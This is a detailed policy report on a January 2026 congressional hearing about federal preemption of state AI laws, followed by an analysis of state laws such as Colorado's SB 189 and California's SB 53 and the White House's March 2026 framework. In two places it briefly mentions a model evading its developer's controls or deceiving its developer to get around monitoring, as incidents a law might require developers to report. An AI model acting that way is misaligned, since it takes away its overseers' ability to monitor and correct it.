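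The argument is also weaker support for preemption than it seems, because it explains why a start-up might prefer one set of rules to 50 but not how strict that set should be. A national 15-day deadline for incident reports would spare a start-up from tracking 50 deadlines just as well as a national law that required no reports. To choose between them, Congress would need to know what the administration wanted the federal rules to do.

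### What the federal rules might contain

David Rouzer, a North Carolina Republican, asked Kratsios whether the lack of federal preemption was the main hurdle to innovation and guessed that it would be in the top three. Kratsios said it was "certainly up there". He said the most important part of giving companies clarity was to regulate AI by sector and use. He wanted the Food and Drug Administration to keep regulating AI tools for medical diagnosis and the Federal Aviation Administration to keep regulating drones. He gave the European Union's AI Act, a single law that covers AI across most industries, as an example of what to avoid.

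This is compatible with a national standard, because rules can be the same in every state and still differ between medicine and aviation. But it leaves no agency responsible for some problems. The Food and Drug Administration can demand reports about a faulty diagnostic tool, but Kratsios did not say which agency would receive reports about a general-purpose chatbot that gave a customer dangerous advice, or about a model that evaded its developer's controls before anyone had put it to use. He also did not say what would happen to state rules within a sector. States license doctors and regulate insurers, and may want rules on how both use AI. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, took his answer as a hint that the framework would leave room for sector-specific regulation. Both of his examples were federal agencies, so his answer isn't evidence that it would also leave room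 for state rules.

Other members asked about risks that no single agency covers. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked how the administration was thinking about AI systems that improve themselves and might become superintelligent. Kratsios said the government should fund research on such systems, but that regulating "hypothetical harms" would hurt the AI economy and could do more harm than good. "We'll see," Whitesides replied, adding that the future of the human race was at stake. Beyer raised the issue again at the end of the hearing, saying that theoretical risks could soon become real.

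The disagreement is about whether proof would come early enough to be useful. If the first serious failures of advanced AI are small, lawmakers can learn from them and write better rules than they could have in advance, which supports Kratsios's position, but if an early failure could be catastrophic, waiting for it would defeat the purpose of the rules. Whitesides asked for a plan, not a particular law, and research funding is not much of a plan for systems that, as he said, "are moving very, very quickly".

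Under Kratsios's principle, a state duty to report incidents could survive because it concerns events that have already happened, unlike a duty to assess catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Roll Call noted in its report on the hearing that California, Obernolte's state, requires developers to file information on such risks. If the White House applied the principle to its draft, federal law would displace a requirement like California's without putting anything similar in its place.

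His other answers also pointed toward a federal role with few new duties for developers:

- Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked how the government should help to reduce AI's risks. Kratsios said that NIST should develop better ways to measure and evaluate models, which any industry could then use.
- Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, described a bill she had introduced with Obernolte to standardize the documents that report how an AI model performed in tests. She compared them to nutrition labels, and companies would use them voluntarily. Kratsios called such ideas things to "look at" and said that people put too much emphasis on evaluating a handful of frontier models, when most businesses would use smaller models adapted to their own data.
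- Obernolte asked whether Congress should write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, so that each new administration would not have to start again. He thinks the center's tests could serve as a shared toolbox for the agencies that regulate each sector. Kratsios praised its work on standards and did not say yes or no.
- Whitesides asked what developers should have to do to keep children safe. Kratsios said the administration was looking for gaps in the existing safeguards, and he mentioned AI education and the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. He did not name a duty that developers should have.

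When Lofgren asked about Grok, Kratsios said that misuse called for accountability, "not necessarily blanket restrictions on the use and development" of the technology. This answer favors regulating how AI is used over how it is developed. Taken with his other answers, it suggests a national standard that would rely on existing regulators, voluntary tests, research money and penalties for misuse. He was answering questions, not presenting a draft, and the administration could still have chosen something stricter. But for a state that regulates how companies develop models, such a standard would have much the same effect as the moratorium that the Senate had removed six months earlier by 99 votes to 1.

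### What the states would keep

Two Republicans drew out more about the states' role. Mike Kennedy of Utah spoke right after a Democrat had criticized a moratorium, and he followed up on her point. Utah has a regulatory sandbox, in which the state relaxes some rules or limits a company's liability so that the company can try out a product under supervision. Kennedy asked how the federal government could work with states that have such "positive policies".

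The reply praised states that create sandboxes or encourage innovation for doing what "we would love more states to be doing", and added that the national framework should encourage them. The transcript attributes this reply to Obernolte, but Kratsios almost certainly gave it. Kennedy had put the question to him, and the reply includes the phrase "sensible national policy framework", which he also used with Obernolte and Beyer. Route Fifty attributes the reply to Kratsios too, but this is weak evidence because the publication made a mistake about the other remark.

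The answer fits the AI Action Plan, which recommends sandboxes, and the order, which lets the Commerce Department name state laws that promote innovation. In the other half of Utah's approach, the state's AI office proposes new regulations after a trial, as KSL's *Rep. Kennedy* describes. Kratsios did not say whether Utah could keep those regulations. Kennedy may not mind the state losing some independence. In April he told the Deseret News, whose article KSL carried, that he hoped the administration would "lift the template" from Utah and put it into federal policy. He seems to care more about making the national standard resemble Utah's law than about letting every state write its own.

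Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, asked which federal laws do the most to slow the construction of data centers and power plants for AI. Kratsios said Congress could improve the main environmental review law, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. But he said most of the bottlenecks "come down to state and local provisions", because the administration had already done all it could on the federal side.

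His answer seems inconsistent with the order, which tells Kratsios and Sacks to leave state laws on AI computing and data centers alone. If state and local rules are the main obstacle to building data centers, one would expect a White House that wants to remove obstacles to AI to override them. The exemption makes more sense politically. DeSantis had warned in November that preemption would stop states from acting on data centers' use of power and water, and McBride told Kratsios that countless people in Delaware were worried about the same things.

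Kratsios described a different way around the problem, in which technology companies would pay the full cost of their projects so that local people have less reason to object. He told McBride that Microsoft had promised that week to cover all generation costs for its data centers. The order's exception for permitting reforms may offer another route. Congress could rewrite permitting rules for large projects of every kind, and data centers would benefit even if the new rules displaced some state ones. The order does not explain the exception, so its scope is unclear.

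### Broadband money, "truthful outputs" and "onerous" laws

Three Democrats challenged the parts of the order that took effect without Congress. Luz Rivas of California, an engineer and former state legislator, had led House colleagues in opposing the moratorium in 2025. She called the order the "newest version" of the moratorium and said it would withhold broadband money from states "at the whim of the Trump administration". She described the idea as a handout to "billionaire tech bros" and said the federal government should learn from states like California instead of punishing them.

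The comparison with a moratorium is inexact because a state willing to risk losing the money or being sued may keep enforcing its AI laws. But the effect could be similar for a state that needs the money. Rivas ended her time without asking Kratsios about this, so he did not reply.

Valerie Foushee of North Carolina reminded Kratsios that the order has the Secretary of Commerce consult him in identifying state laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs". She asked what a truthful output is, and on what legal basis and by what process the administration would determine the truth. She also asked whether the phrase covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, or all machine learning models, including those that detect breast cancer.

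Kratsios referred her each time to a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget. He said he was not familiar with its details and did not work on "procurement guidance". He did not give its title, but the office's director, Russell Vought, had issued one that fits his description, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). That memo carries out a different executive order, from July 2025, on what Trump called "woke AI" in the federal government. Vought signed it on 11 December, the same day Trump signed the order on state laws, which may explain the confusion.

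The memo does not answer her questions. It sets out what federal agencies should require when they buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Vought expressly excludes regulatory action on the use of AI outside federal agencies, and judging a state's law is much closer to such action than to buying software. Agencies may ask a vendor whether it changed a model to comply with another government's regulations, which would include a state's, but the memo does not treat such changes as untruthful.

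Foushee was right about Kratsios's role. The order requires the Commerce Secretary to consult the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, which the cover page of Kratsios's testimony lists as his second title. The phrase appears again in the order's instructions to the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman must consult Sacks but not Kratsios. Neither passage defines it. Both refer to "AI models" in general, so on a plain reading they include the medical tools Foushee asked about, whereas Vought's memo mainly concerns language models.

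Her breast cancer example shows why a definition matters. Suppose a model estimates each patient's chance of cancer from a scan and recommends another test when the chance is above 10%. It misses more cancers in one group of women than in others, so a state makes the developer lower the threshold for that group to 7%. A woman in that group with an estimated chance of 8% now gets a recommendation she would not have had before. The state has plainly altered the model's output, but the estimate is the same, so it is hard to say that the model has become less truthful. Commerce would have to decide whether to list such a law. Eight weeks before the deadline, one of the officials it had to consult could not explain the standard for deciding.

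Beyer spoke last. He asked what part of the Constitution gives the director of OSTP the power to overrule state legislatures, since the order has Kratsios help decide which laws are onerous. Kratsios said that "as a director" he was not responsible for this, and that the Secretary of Commerce would act in consultation with him. Beyer then asked whether Kratsios would have a say in the criteria. Kratsios said that was "a process to be determined" and that it "sits at Commerce".

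Kratsios's first answer is accurate but incomplete. Commerce publishes the list, and the list does not overrule any law by itself, so Beyer overstated the power involved. But Kratsios did not mention all of his roles. He advises Commerce, advises the Justice Department's task force on which laws to challenge, and writes the legislative recommendation with Sacks, so few people had more ways to influence what would happen to a state's AI law.

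His second answer left out the order's criteria for the list, which he could have cited. But those criteria are vague, and the order does not specify how much of a burden is too much, so the process still had to settle most of what Beyer wanted to know.

Beyer gave Kratsios four examples: Colorado's effort to stop AI discrimination in hiring, California's transparency rules for AI models, New York's requirement to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and a Florida measure against apps that make sexualized images. Kratsios repeated the three exemptions and said that there would be "more we can work on together", but did not comment on any of the examples. Only the Florida measure looks likely to fit an exemption, and only if it protects children. The transcript records Beyer as saying images "in mirrors", presumably a mishearing of "of minors".

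### How bipartisan the doubts were

Eleven Republicans and eleven Democrats questioned Kratsios, and four from each party raised preemption or the order. Of those eight, five asked him about it, while Lofgren, Rivas and Mike Haridopolos, a Florida Republican, only commented.

| Member | What the member raised | View of the December 2025 order | View of a national standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
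| Jay Obernolte, Republican, California | Where to draw the line between federal and state lanes | Welcomed its call for Congress to act | For it, with a defined role for states |
| David Rouzer, Republican, North Carolina | Lack of preemption as a hurdle to innovation | None stated | Appeared to favor it |
| Mike Kennedy, Republican, Utah | Utah's regulatory sandbox | None stated | Wanted cooperation with states like Utah |
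| Mike Haridopolos, Republican, Florida | A "parallel lane" for the states | None stated | Endorsed Obernolte's approach |
| Zoe Lofgren, Democrat, California | The administration's power over state laws | Unconstitutional | Against preemption while Congress passes nothing |
| Luz Rivas, Democrat, California | Broadband money | Opposed | None stated |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | The meaning of "truthful outputs" | Questioned its terms | None stated |
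| Don Beyer, Democrat, Virginia | Who decides which laws are "onerous" | Opposed its threats to states | For it, if it is "meaningful" |

No Republican criticized the order. Obernolte, Kennedy and Haridopolos wanted states to have some role, but all three spoke as supporters of the administration's AI policy. Haridopolos mentioned the parallel lane in a single sentence while thanking Obernolte. Before that, Haridopolos had given Kratsios most of his five minutes to say what he needed from Congress. Kratsios asked for money and data-sharing rules for the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to scientific research, but he did not ask for preemption. That may reflect the committee's role in overseeing research more than his priorities.

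The Democrats objected to the order's threats and to the amount of power it gave the administration, though Lofgren and Beyer indicated that they could accept limits on state law under the right conditions. The doubts were bipartisan only in that members of both parties refused to leave the states with no role. Only Democrats objected to what the president had already done. The other 14 questioners did not raise the subject, but they had five minutes each and the hearing was about something else, so their silence is not evidence either way.

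Reporters described the two-hour hearing differently. MeriTalk wrote that "blanket preemption of most AI laws" had "raised some eyebrows, even from Republicans", but the order did not preempt any law, and the only Republican MeriTalk named was Obernolte, who supports preemption. Roll Call's subheading, "Bipartisan support for state laws complicates outlook", was more accurate, though Obernolte defended the states' right to a role without defending any particular state law, and Kennedy praised only Utah's. *White House pledges to work with Congress on 'sensible' AI regulation* (Whitford, 2026) reported that the White House and congressional Republicans had committed to a framework that preempts certain types of state law, with few details on scope or timing. *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (McKenzie, 2026) said that Obernolte took a more generous view of the administration's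 position than Lofgren did. The transcript supports both articles on where the Republicans stood.

Roll Call was still right that the outlook was complicated. Republicans who accept that states should have some role in regulating AI must then decide whether that role covers their own states' laws. Kennedy had already begun to make the case for Utah's. Kratsios could agree with Kennedy, Obernolte and Haridopolos because nobody had yet seen a draft that would override any particular state's law.

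Obernolte and Beyer came closest to bipartisan agreement. Both called the states laboratories of democracy, and both wanted Congress to write a national framework. Beyer said he agreed with the chairman that the country should not have a "Tower of Babel" of state laws once a meaningful framework exists. He offered to help Kratsios write the framework, calling this "a plea and an offer", and Kratsios accepted.

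Beyer and Obernolte differed on what should happen in the meantime. Beyer said that only one of some 80 bipartisan proposals from Obernolte's task force, the Take It Down Act, had become law. He thought it wrong to "hamstring" the states while Congress had done so little. Obernolte wanted the federal government to go first, and Beyer noted that they disagreed about the moratorium.

The two men could also disagree over what "meaningful" requires. Both could probably accept losing a state's 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents if Congress required companies to report them within 30 days. If Congress overrode the state deadline and required no reports, Obernolte's lanes would still allow it, because Congress can reserve a subject for itself and then leave it unregulated. Beyer would be much less likely to call that a framework. Kratsios had not told either of them which kind of law the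 White House would propose.

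## The state laws at stake and who supports them

The four laws Beyer raised with Kratsios have little in common. Colorado's covered almost any organization that let software influence decisions about people, while California's main transparency law covers a handful of companies that train the largest AI models. New York's law deals with chatbots and Florida's with fake sexual images. Overriding all of them would create different opponents in each state. Some of the laws have changed since the hearing, and Colorado's AI Act, the only law Trump named in the December 2025 order, no longer exists.

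### Colorado replaces its AI Act

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to take care to prevent discrimination, assess the risks in advance and notify the state attorney general about them. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide for businesses, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the act. Legislators repeatedly postponed its start date, and it never took effect.

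On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 189, a replacement that removes the duty of care and the risk assessments. From 1 January 2027 the new law applies when software "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

Suppose an employer's software ranks 200 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 applications. The 2024 act would have made the employer assess the software for discrimination. Under SB 189, the employer must tell applicants that it uses the software, which it can do through a public notice. It must also give an applicant ranked 150th a plain explanation of the software's role within 30 days of rejecting her. She can have mistakes in her personal data corrected, but she has no right to have the score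 itself changed. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, though the employer has to agree only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that this "puts it more on the individual". An individual will struggle to detect discrimination because she sees only her own result, not the pattern across 200 applicants. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University therefore thought that dropping the assessments, which can catch bias before it harms anyone, was the wrong choice. Both spoke to the Denver Post, whose article the Miami Herald published as *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026).

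Trump's objection that Colorado might force AI models to give false results is much weaker against a law that mostly requires explanations. But Trump was only partly responsible for the rewrite. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, and the bill's main sponsor, the Democratic senator Robert Rodriguez, said that the assessments were the main problem for start-ups and their investors. Rodriguez, who told The Colorado Sun (2026) that "everybody lost and everybody won," tried privately to restore the assessments but gave up because doing so could have broken the deal.

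Only the attorney general can enforce SB 189. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. His office was still writing the detailed rules in October, and the draft kept the January start date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

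### Rules for the largest developers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

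The law defines these incidents narrowly. A chatbot that gave one customer dangerous medical advice would not normally count. A model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring would count only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident.

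Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state does not set a standard for the framework, so a company could apparently comply with a weak one. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to The National Law Review.

SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lofgren was presumably thinking of SB 1047 when she told Kratsios that some California proposals went beyond what a state should do. Wiener weakened SB 53 further before it passed by removing a requirement for independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and lowering the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, supported the bill. Several technology trade groups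 opposed it or wanted more changes.

SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adding rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The legislature thus accepted the case for uniform rules within the state, which makes it harder for Californians to argue that preemption is wrong in principle. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, though, SB 53 replaced local rules with state ones.

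New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump signed his order. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026).

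Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped. Starting in 2028, large developers must undergo an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company follows its own policies, not whether those policies are good enough. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic senator who sponsored the bill, dismissed Trump's threats. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she said in an Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

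### Narrower laws on data, chatbots, images and government use

Beyer may also have meant AB 2013 when he mentioned California's transparency rules. Since January 2026, this law has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post documentation about its training data. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022 and applies again after each substantial modification. A two-person company that retrains an existing model and releases the result could therefore have to publish the documentation.

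New York's chatbot law applies to AI companions, programs that simulate an ongoing personal relationship. Since November 2025, operators have had to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Because the law protects adults as well as children, the order's exemption for child safety would cover only part of it.

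A 2024 Florida law makes it a crime to create or knowingly possess AI-generated sexual images of children. Another Florida law, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in June 2025, requires platforms to remove fake sexual images of children or adults within 48 hours of a valid request. The federal Take It Down Act sets the same deadline. Members of Congress could probably agree to leave these state laws alone, because doing so would make AI rules only slightly less uniform across the country.

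In 2025, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, signed a broader law, HB 149. Hall told the Denver Post that it resembles Colorado's original act but applies mostly to government agencies. For example, agencies must tell people when they are interacting with AI and may not use it to score citizens on their behavior. Some of the law's bans also cover private companies, but these are aimed at intentional wrongdoing, such as building a system in order to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. An employer would not violate the law just because its software rejected more applicants from one group. The White House would find much less to dislike in this law than in Colorado's 2024 act.

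Utah's legislature created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, in a law that also requires businesses to disclose some uses of generative AI. Besides running the sandbox that Kennedy praised, the office studied chatbots that offer mental health support. The legislature then passed a law in 2025 that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies can do with users' health information. A national standard could override rules like these.

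### How state legislators voted

The votes show support in both parties, but mostly for mild laws.

| Law | Final votes | How the parties split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | House 41-22, Senate 28-7 | In the House, Democrats 39-6 in favor and Republicans 16-2 against |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Assembly 59-7, Senate 29-8 | At least two Republicans in the Assembly voted yes |
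| Colorado's SB 189, 2026 | House 57-6, Senate 34-1 | Most Republicans voted yes, and all the no votes were Republican |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Nearly unanimous | Large majorities of both parties voted yes |

Colorado offers the clearest comparison because it passed a strict AI law and then a mild one. The strict law had nine sponsors, all Democrats, and LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows that only two House Republicans voted for it. The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* reported that the mild law passed in 2026 by a combined vote of 91 to 7. Republicans who voted for it were also voting to repeal the strict law, so their votes are weak evidence that Colorado Republicans want the state to regulate AI. At most, the votes show that they accept a mild state law.

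California's record is also less bipartisan than the early votes suggest. The Senate approved SB 53 by 37-0 in May 2025, and three Republicans joined nine Democrats to support it in an Assembly committee on 1 July, according to Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025). But at that point the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Later in July, Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records eight Senate votes against the final version. Two of the three committee Republicans, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, are still among the 59 supporters listed in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), but the third, Ali Macedo, is not.

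Illinois is better evidence of Republican support for regulation, because SB 315 added duties and repealed none, after Trump had threatened states that added them. Still, Republicans are a small minority in the Illinois legislature and could not have stopped the bill, so they gave up little by voting for it.

### Governors, attorneys general and White House pressure

Governors do not divide neatly by party either. DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, both Republicans, led governors' opposition to federal preemption in 2025. Polis, a Democrat, publicly supported the ten-year moratorium, although his attorney general, Phil Weiser, was among the 40 who opposed it, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. The attorneys general and state legislators who signed the 2025 letters did not necessarily favor strict rules. A Republican attorney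 general, for example, may oppose preemption to keep the power to sue under existing consumer protection law.

In 2026 the White House also tried to stop states from passing new AI laws. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, describes direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah. This was awkward because Kratsios had praised Utah's approach in January, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had spent the previous autumn arguing against preemption.

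The campaign did not stop Republicans from proposing AI laws. MultiState found that legislation kept increasing in 2026, with bills from both parties. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, told the Associated Press in June that state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Bill counts are a crude measure of the campaign's effect, because they don't show whether it defeated bills or discouraged lawmakers from writing them.

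The clearest retreat MultiState reports was in Virginia, where Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office. Lawmakers there held back on AI bills because the order threatened broadband money, even though the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for naming the state laws it considered onerous. This supports Bullock's view that a funding threat can work before any court has ruled on it, and it suggests that money may have influenced state legislators more than party loyalty did.

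### What the polls measure

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. The share who were more concerned was nearly the same among Republicans (50%) and Democrats (51%).

The Denver Post also cited a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 55% of respondents said AI was doing more harm than good and 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate it. The 74% figure does not prove that most Republicans agree. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample and everyone else wanted more regulation, the total would reach 74% with only about one Republican in eight agreeing.

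None of these questions were about who should write the rules. Someone who thinks the government is doing too little might be equally happy with a strict federal or state law. The polls are therefore a much bigger problem for proposals that would remove state rules and replace them with little, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, than for a national standard that imposes its own duties. Rodriguez, a state legislator, said that the polling was bad in both parties and that "people want us to do something".

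### Do 50 sets of rules hurt start-ups most?

Kratsios claims that a patchwork of state laws hurts start-ups most. This makes sense for any law that costs about the same to follow regardless of a company's size. If a lawyer charges $20,000 to work out what one state requires, that is 2% of revenue for a start-up with $1 million in annual revenue and 0.004% for a company with $500 million. Doing this for five states would cost the start-up 10% of its revenue.

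Whether start-ups face anything like this depends on which laws apply to them.

| Law | Who has to comply | In force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
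| California's rules on automated decisions | Businesses above any one of three size or data thresholds | From January 2027 |
| Texas's HB 149 | Mostly government agencies, plus companies that intend certain harms | Since January 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Nearly anyone who offers generative AI to Californians | Since January 2026 |
| New York's chatbot law | Any operator of an AI companion | Since November 2025 |
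| Colorado's SB 189 | Organizations of any size whose software influences a covered decision | From January 2027 |

The claim is wrong about the first three laws. Hardly any start-up can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, and one that did would still be exempt from most of SB 53 until its revenue passed $500 million. The laws do differ, and after a serious incident a company may have to report to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. But the companies that must meet both deadlines are among the richest in the industry.

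It is more plausible for laws like Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares SB 189 with California's new rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day. California's rules cover companies that have at least about $28 million in revenue, hold data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A company with $5 million in revenue and data on 3,000 people that uses software to rank job applicants would be exempt unless most of its revenue came from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado has no such thresholds, and even nonprofits have to comply.

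If the company grows to $40 million, California's rules could apply as well, but they cover only software that "substantially replaces" human judgment. The company falls outside them if a manager understands the ranking, weighs it against other information and has the authority to depart from it. In Colorado, having such a manager makes no difference as long as the ranking affects who gets hired. The company would then face the kind of cost Kratsios was describing, because it would have to analyze one hiring process under two tests and perhaps write two sets of notices.

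However, far fewer than 50 states have such laws. Rodriguez said in May that no other state had yet passed a law like Colorado's. The Denver Post listed narrower laws on discrimination in Illinois and Connecticut, so a small company that uses hiring software would perhaps have to consider the laws of three or four states. MultiState (2025) counted 1,102 AI bills in the 2025 sessions, but only 33 were broad consumer protection bills like Colorado's and about a dozen concerned the safety of advanced models. Another 320 concerned deepfakes, which few start-ups have reason to produce. In 2026 MultiState added that most of the AI laws states had enacted placed no duties on companies that develop or use AI, such as laws that set up study committees or school guidelines.

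Nobody in this dispute has produced a good estimate of the cost. Crenshaw complained that Colorado's attorney general had published no quantitative analysis of what the new rules would cost businesses, and asked for one. The criticism is fair, but it also means that Crenshaw's group, one of the country's largest business lobbies, was arguing about a burden without an official figure for it.

Supporters of preemption have mostly argued by analogy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that companies were getting the "worst of both worlds" from duplicate and contradictory state rules, and that the cost would fall hardest on small firms, as it had under Europe's privacy law, the GDPR (R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*). But the GDPR is a single law for the whole European Union, so any harm it did to small firms came from its strictness rather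 than from differences between countries' rules. The example supports lighter rules, and a strict national standard would be open to the same objection.

The best evidence on the other side is also indirect. States have responded to start-ups' concerns without help from Congress. California set the thresholds in SB 53 so that most of the law applies only to very large companies, and Colorado dropped the assessments that start-ups disliked most. The remaining burden could still be large. Kratsios was probably right that a law without a size threshold burdens small firms more, but start-ups can ignore the state laws most often called a threat to American AI.

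### Why support for state laws makes a national standard hard to pass

State support matters in Congress mainly because it makes Republican votes unreliable. If three Republican senators refuse to override their states' laws, Republican leaders need ten Democrats instead of seven to reach 60 votes, and the additional Democrats will probably ask for more protection for state laws than the three Republicans did. Agreeing to this could lose the votes of Republicans who wanted a strong override. Leaders could instead try to win back the three Republicans, but this also requires concessions, as Cruz found when he negotiated with Blackburn.

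Those concessions usually take the form of exemptions, and each exemption leaves companies with more state rules to follow. Suppose Congress exempts child safety to satisfy Florida, chatbots to satisfy New York, sandboxes to satisfy Utah and hiring decisions to satisfy Colorado. Each exemption is easy to defend, but together they would leave companies with a new federal law to follow and much the same patchwork of state laws as before.

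The exemptions would also tend to protect the wrong laws for Kratsios's argument. Voters encounter AI as applicants, patients, parents and chatbot users, so laws on how people and businesses use AI have the broadest constituencies. Few voters will ever deal with a frontier developer's safety framework. A bill that gives way to public support would therefore probably keep the rules on use, which can reach small firms, and displace the rules on development, which bind the largest developers. The bill by Obernolte and Trahan roughly does this. As introduced, it would bar new state duties on developers in three areas (risk transparency, audits and incident reports) but keep state rules for those who deploy and use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It would give little relief to a start-up that uses hiring software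 in Colorado.

Members also have to compare state laws with a federal law they cannot yet read. For a member from Illinois, a vote for preemption in early 2026 would have meant giving up whatever the state legislature was about to pass, in return for protections the White House had not yet described. If the federal law turned out to be weak, or Congress never wrote the promised rules, the state would have no easy way to get its authority back. Lofgren and Blackburn, who disagree about most things, both objected to giving up state rules before federal rules were in place. This objection is somewhat weaker because several of the state laws are not in effect either, so members defending them are also partly defending promised protections. Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, and the laws in New York and Illinois start in January 2027.

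Congress has overridden popular state laws before. In September 2003, California passed one of the country's toughest laws against junk email. It banned unsolicited commercial email and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. Before it could take effect on 1 January 2004, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which let companies send such email until the recipient opted out and displaced most state laws on the subject. The Senate had approved its version 97-0, and the House passed the bill 392-5. Members from California and other states with their own laws accepted a weaker national rule, even though most people hated spam.

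The 2003 email law shows that Congress can preempt popular state laws. But members in 2003 had a finished text, so they could see what their constituents would get in exchange for the state law. The text required senders to honor opt-out requests, created criminal penalties for some fraudulent email, let state attorneys general enforce parts of the federal law, and exempted state laws against falsehood and deception. In January 2026, Kratsios could offer members only three exemptions and a promise to work together.

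## The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026

Obernolte ended the January hearing by leaving the record open for ten days so that members could send Kratsios written questions. Nine weeks later, on 20 March, the White House answered the questions they had already asked more fully in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the recommendation that Trump had ordered from Kratsios and Sacks. It is four pages long and contains no draft bill, which left Congress to write the statutory text. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes the recommendations as nonbinding. They changed no state law.

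### What the federal government would do

The recommendations come in seven groups. The last is about preemption, and the other six are mostly about what the federal government should do itself:

- Companies whose AI services children are likely to use would have to check users' ages by "commercially reasonable" means, such as a parent's statement. They would also have to build in features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Parents would get tools to control privacy, screen time and content.
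- Congress would keep new data centers from raising household electricity bills, speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure and strengthen enforcement against AI scams. It would also offer small businesses grants and tax incentives to adopt AI.
- Courts would decide whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted works, which the White House believes is legal. Congress would consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies. It would also consider a federal law against unauthorized AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody and news.
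- Congress would forbid federal officials to pressure AI companies into changing content for partisan reasons, and would give people a way to seek redress if officials did so.
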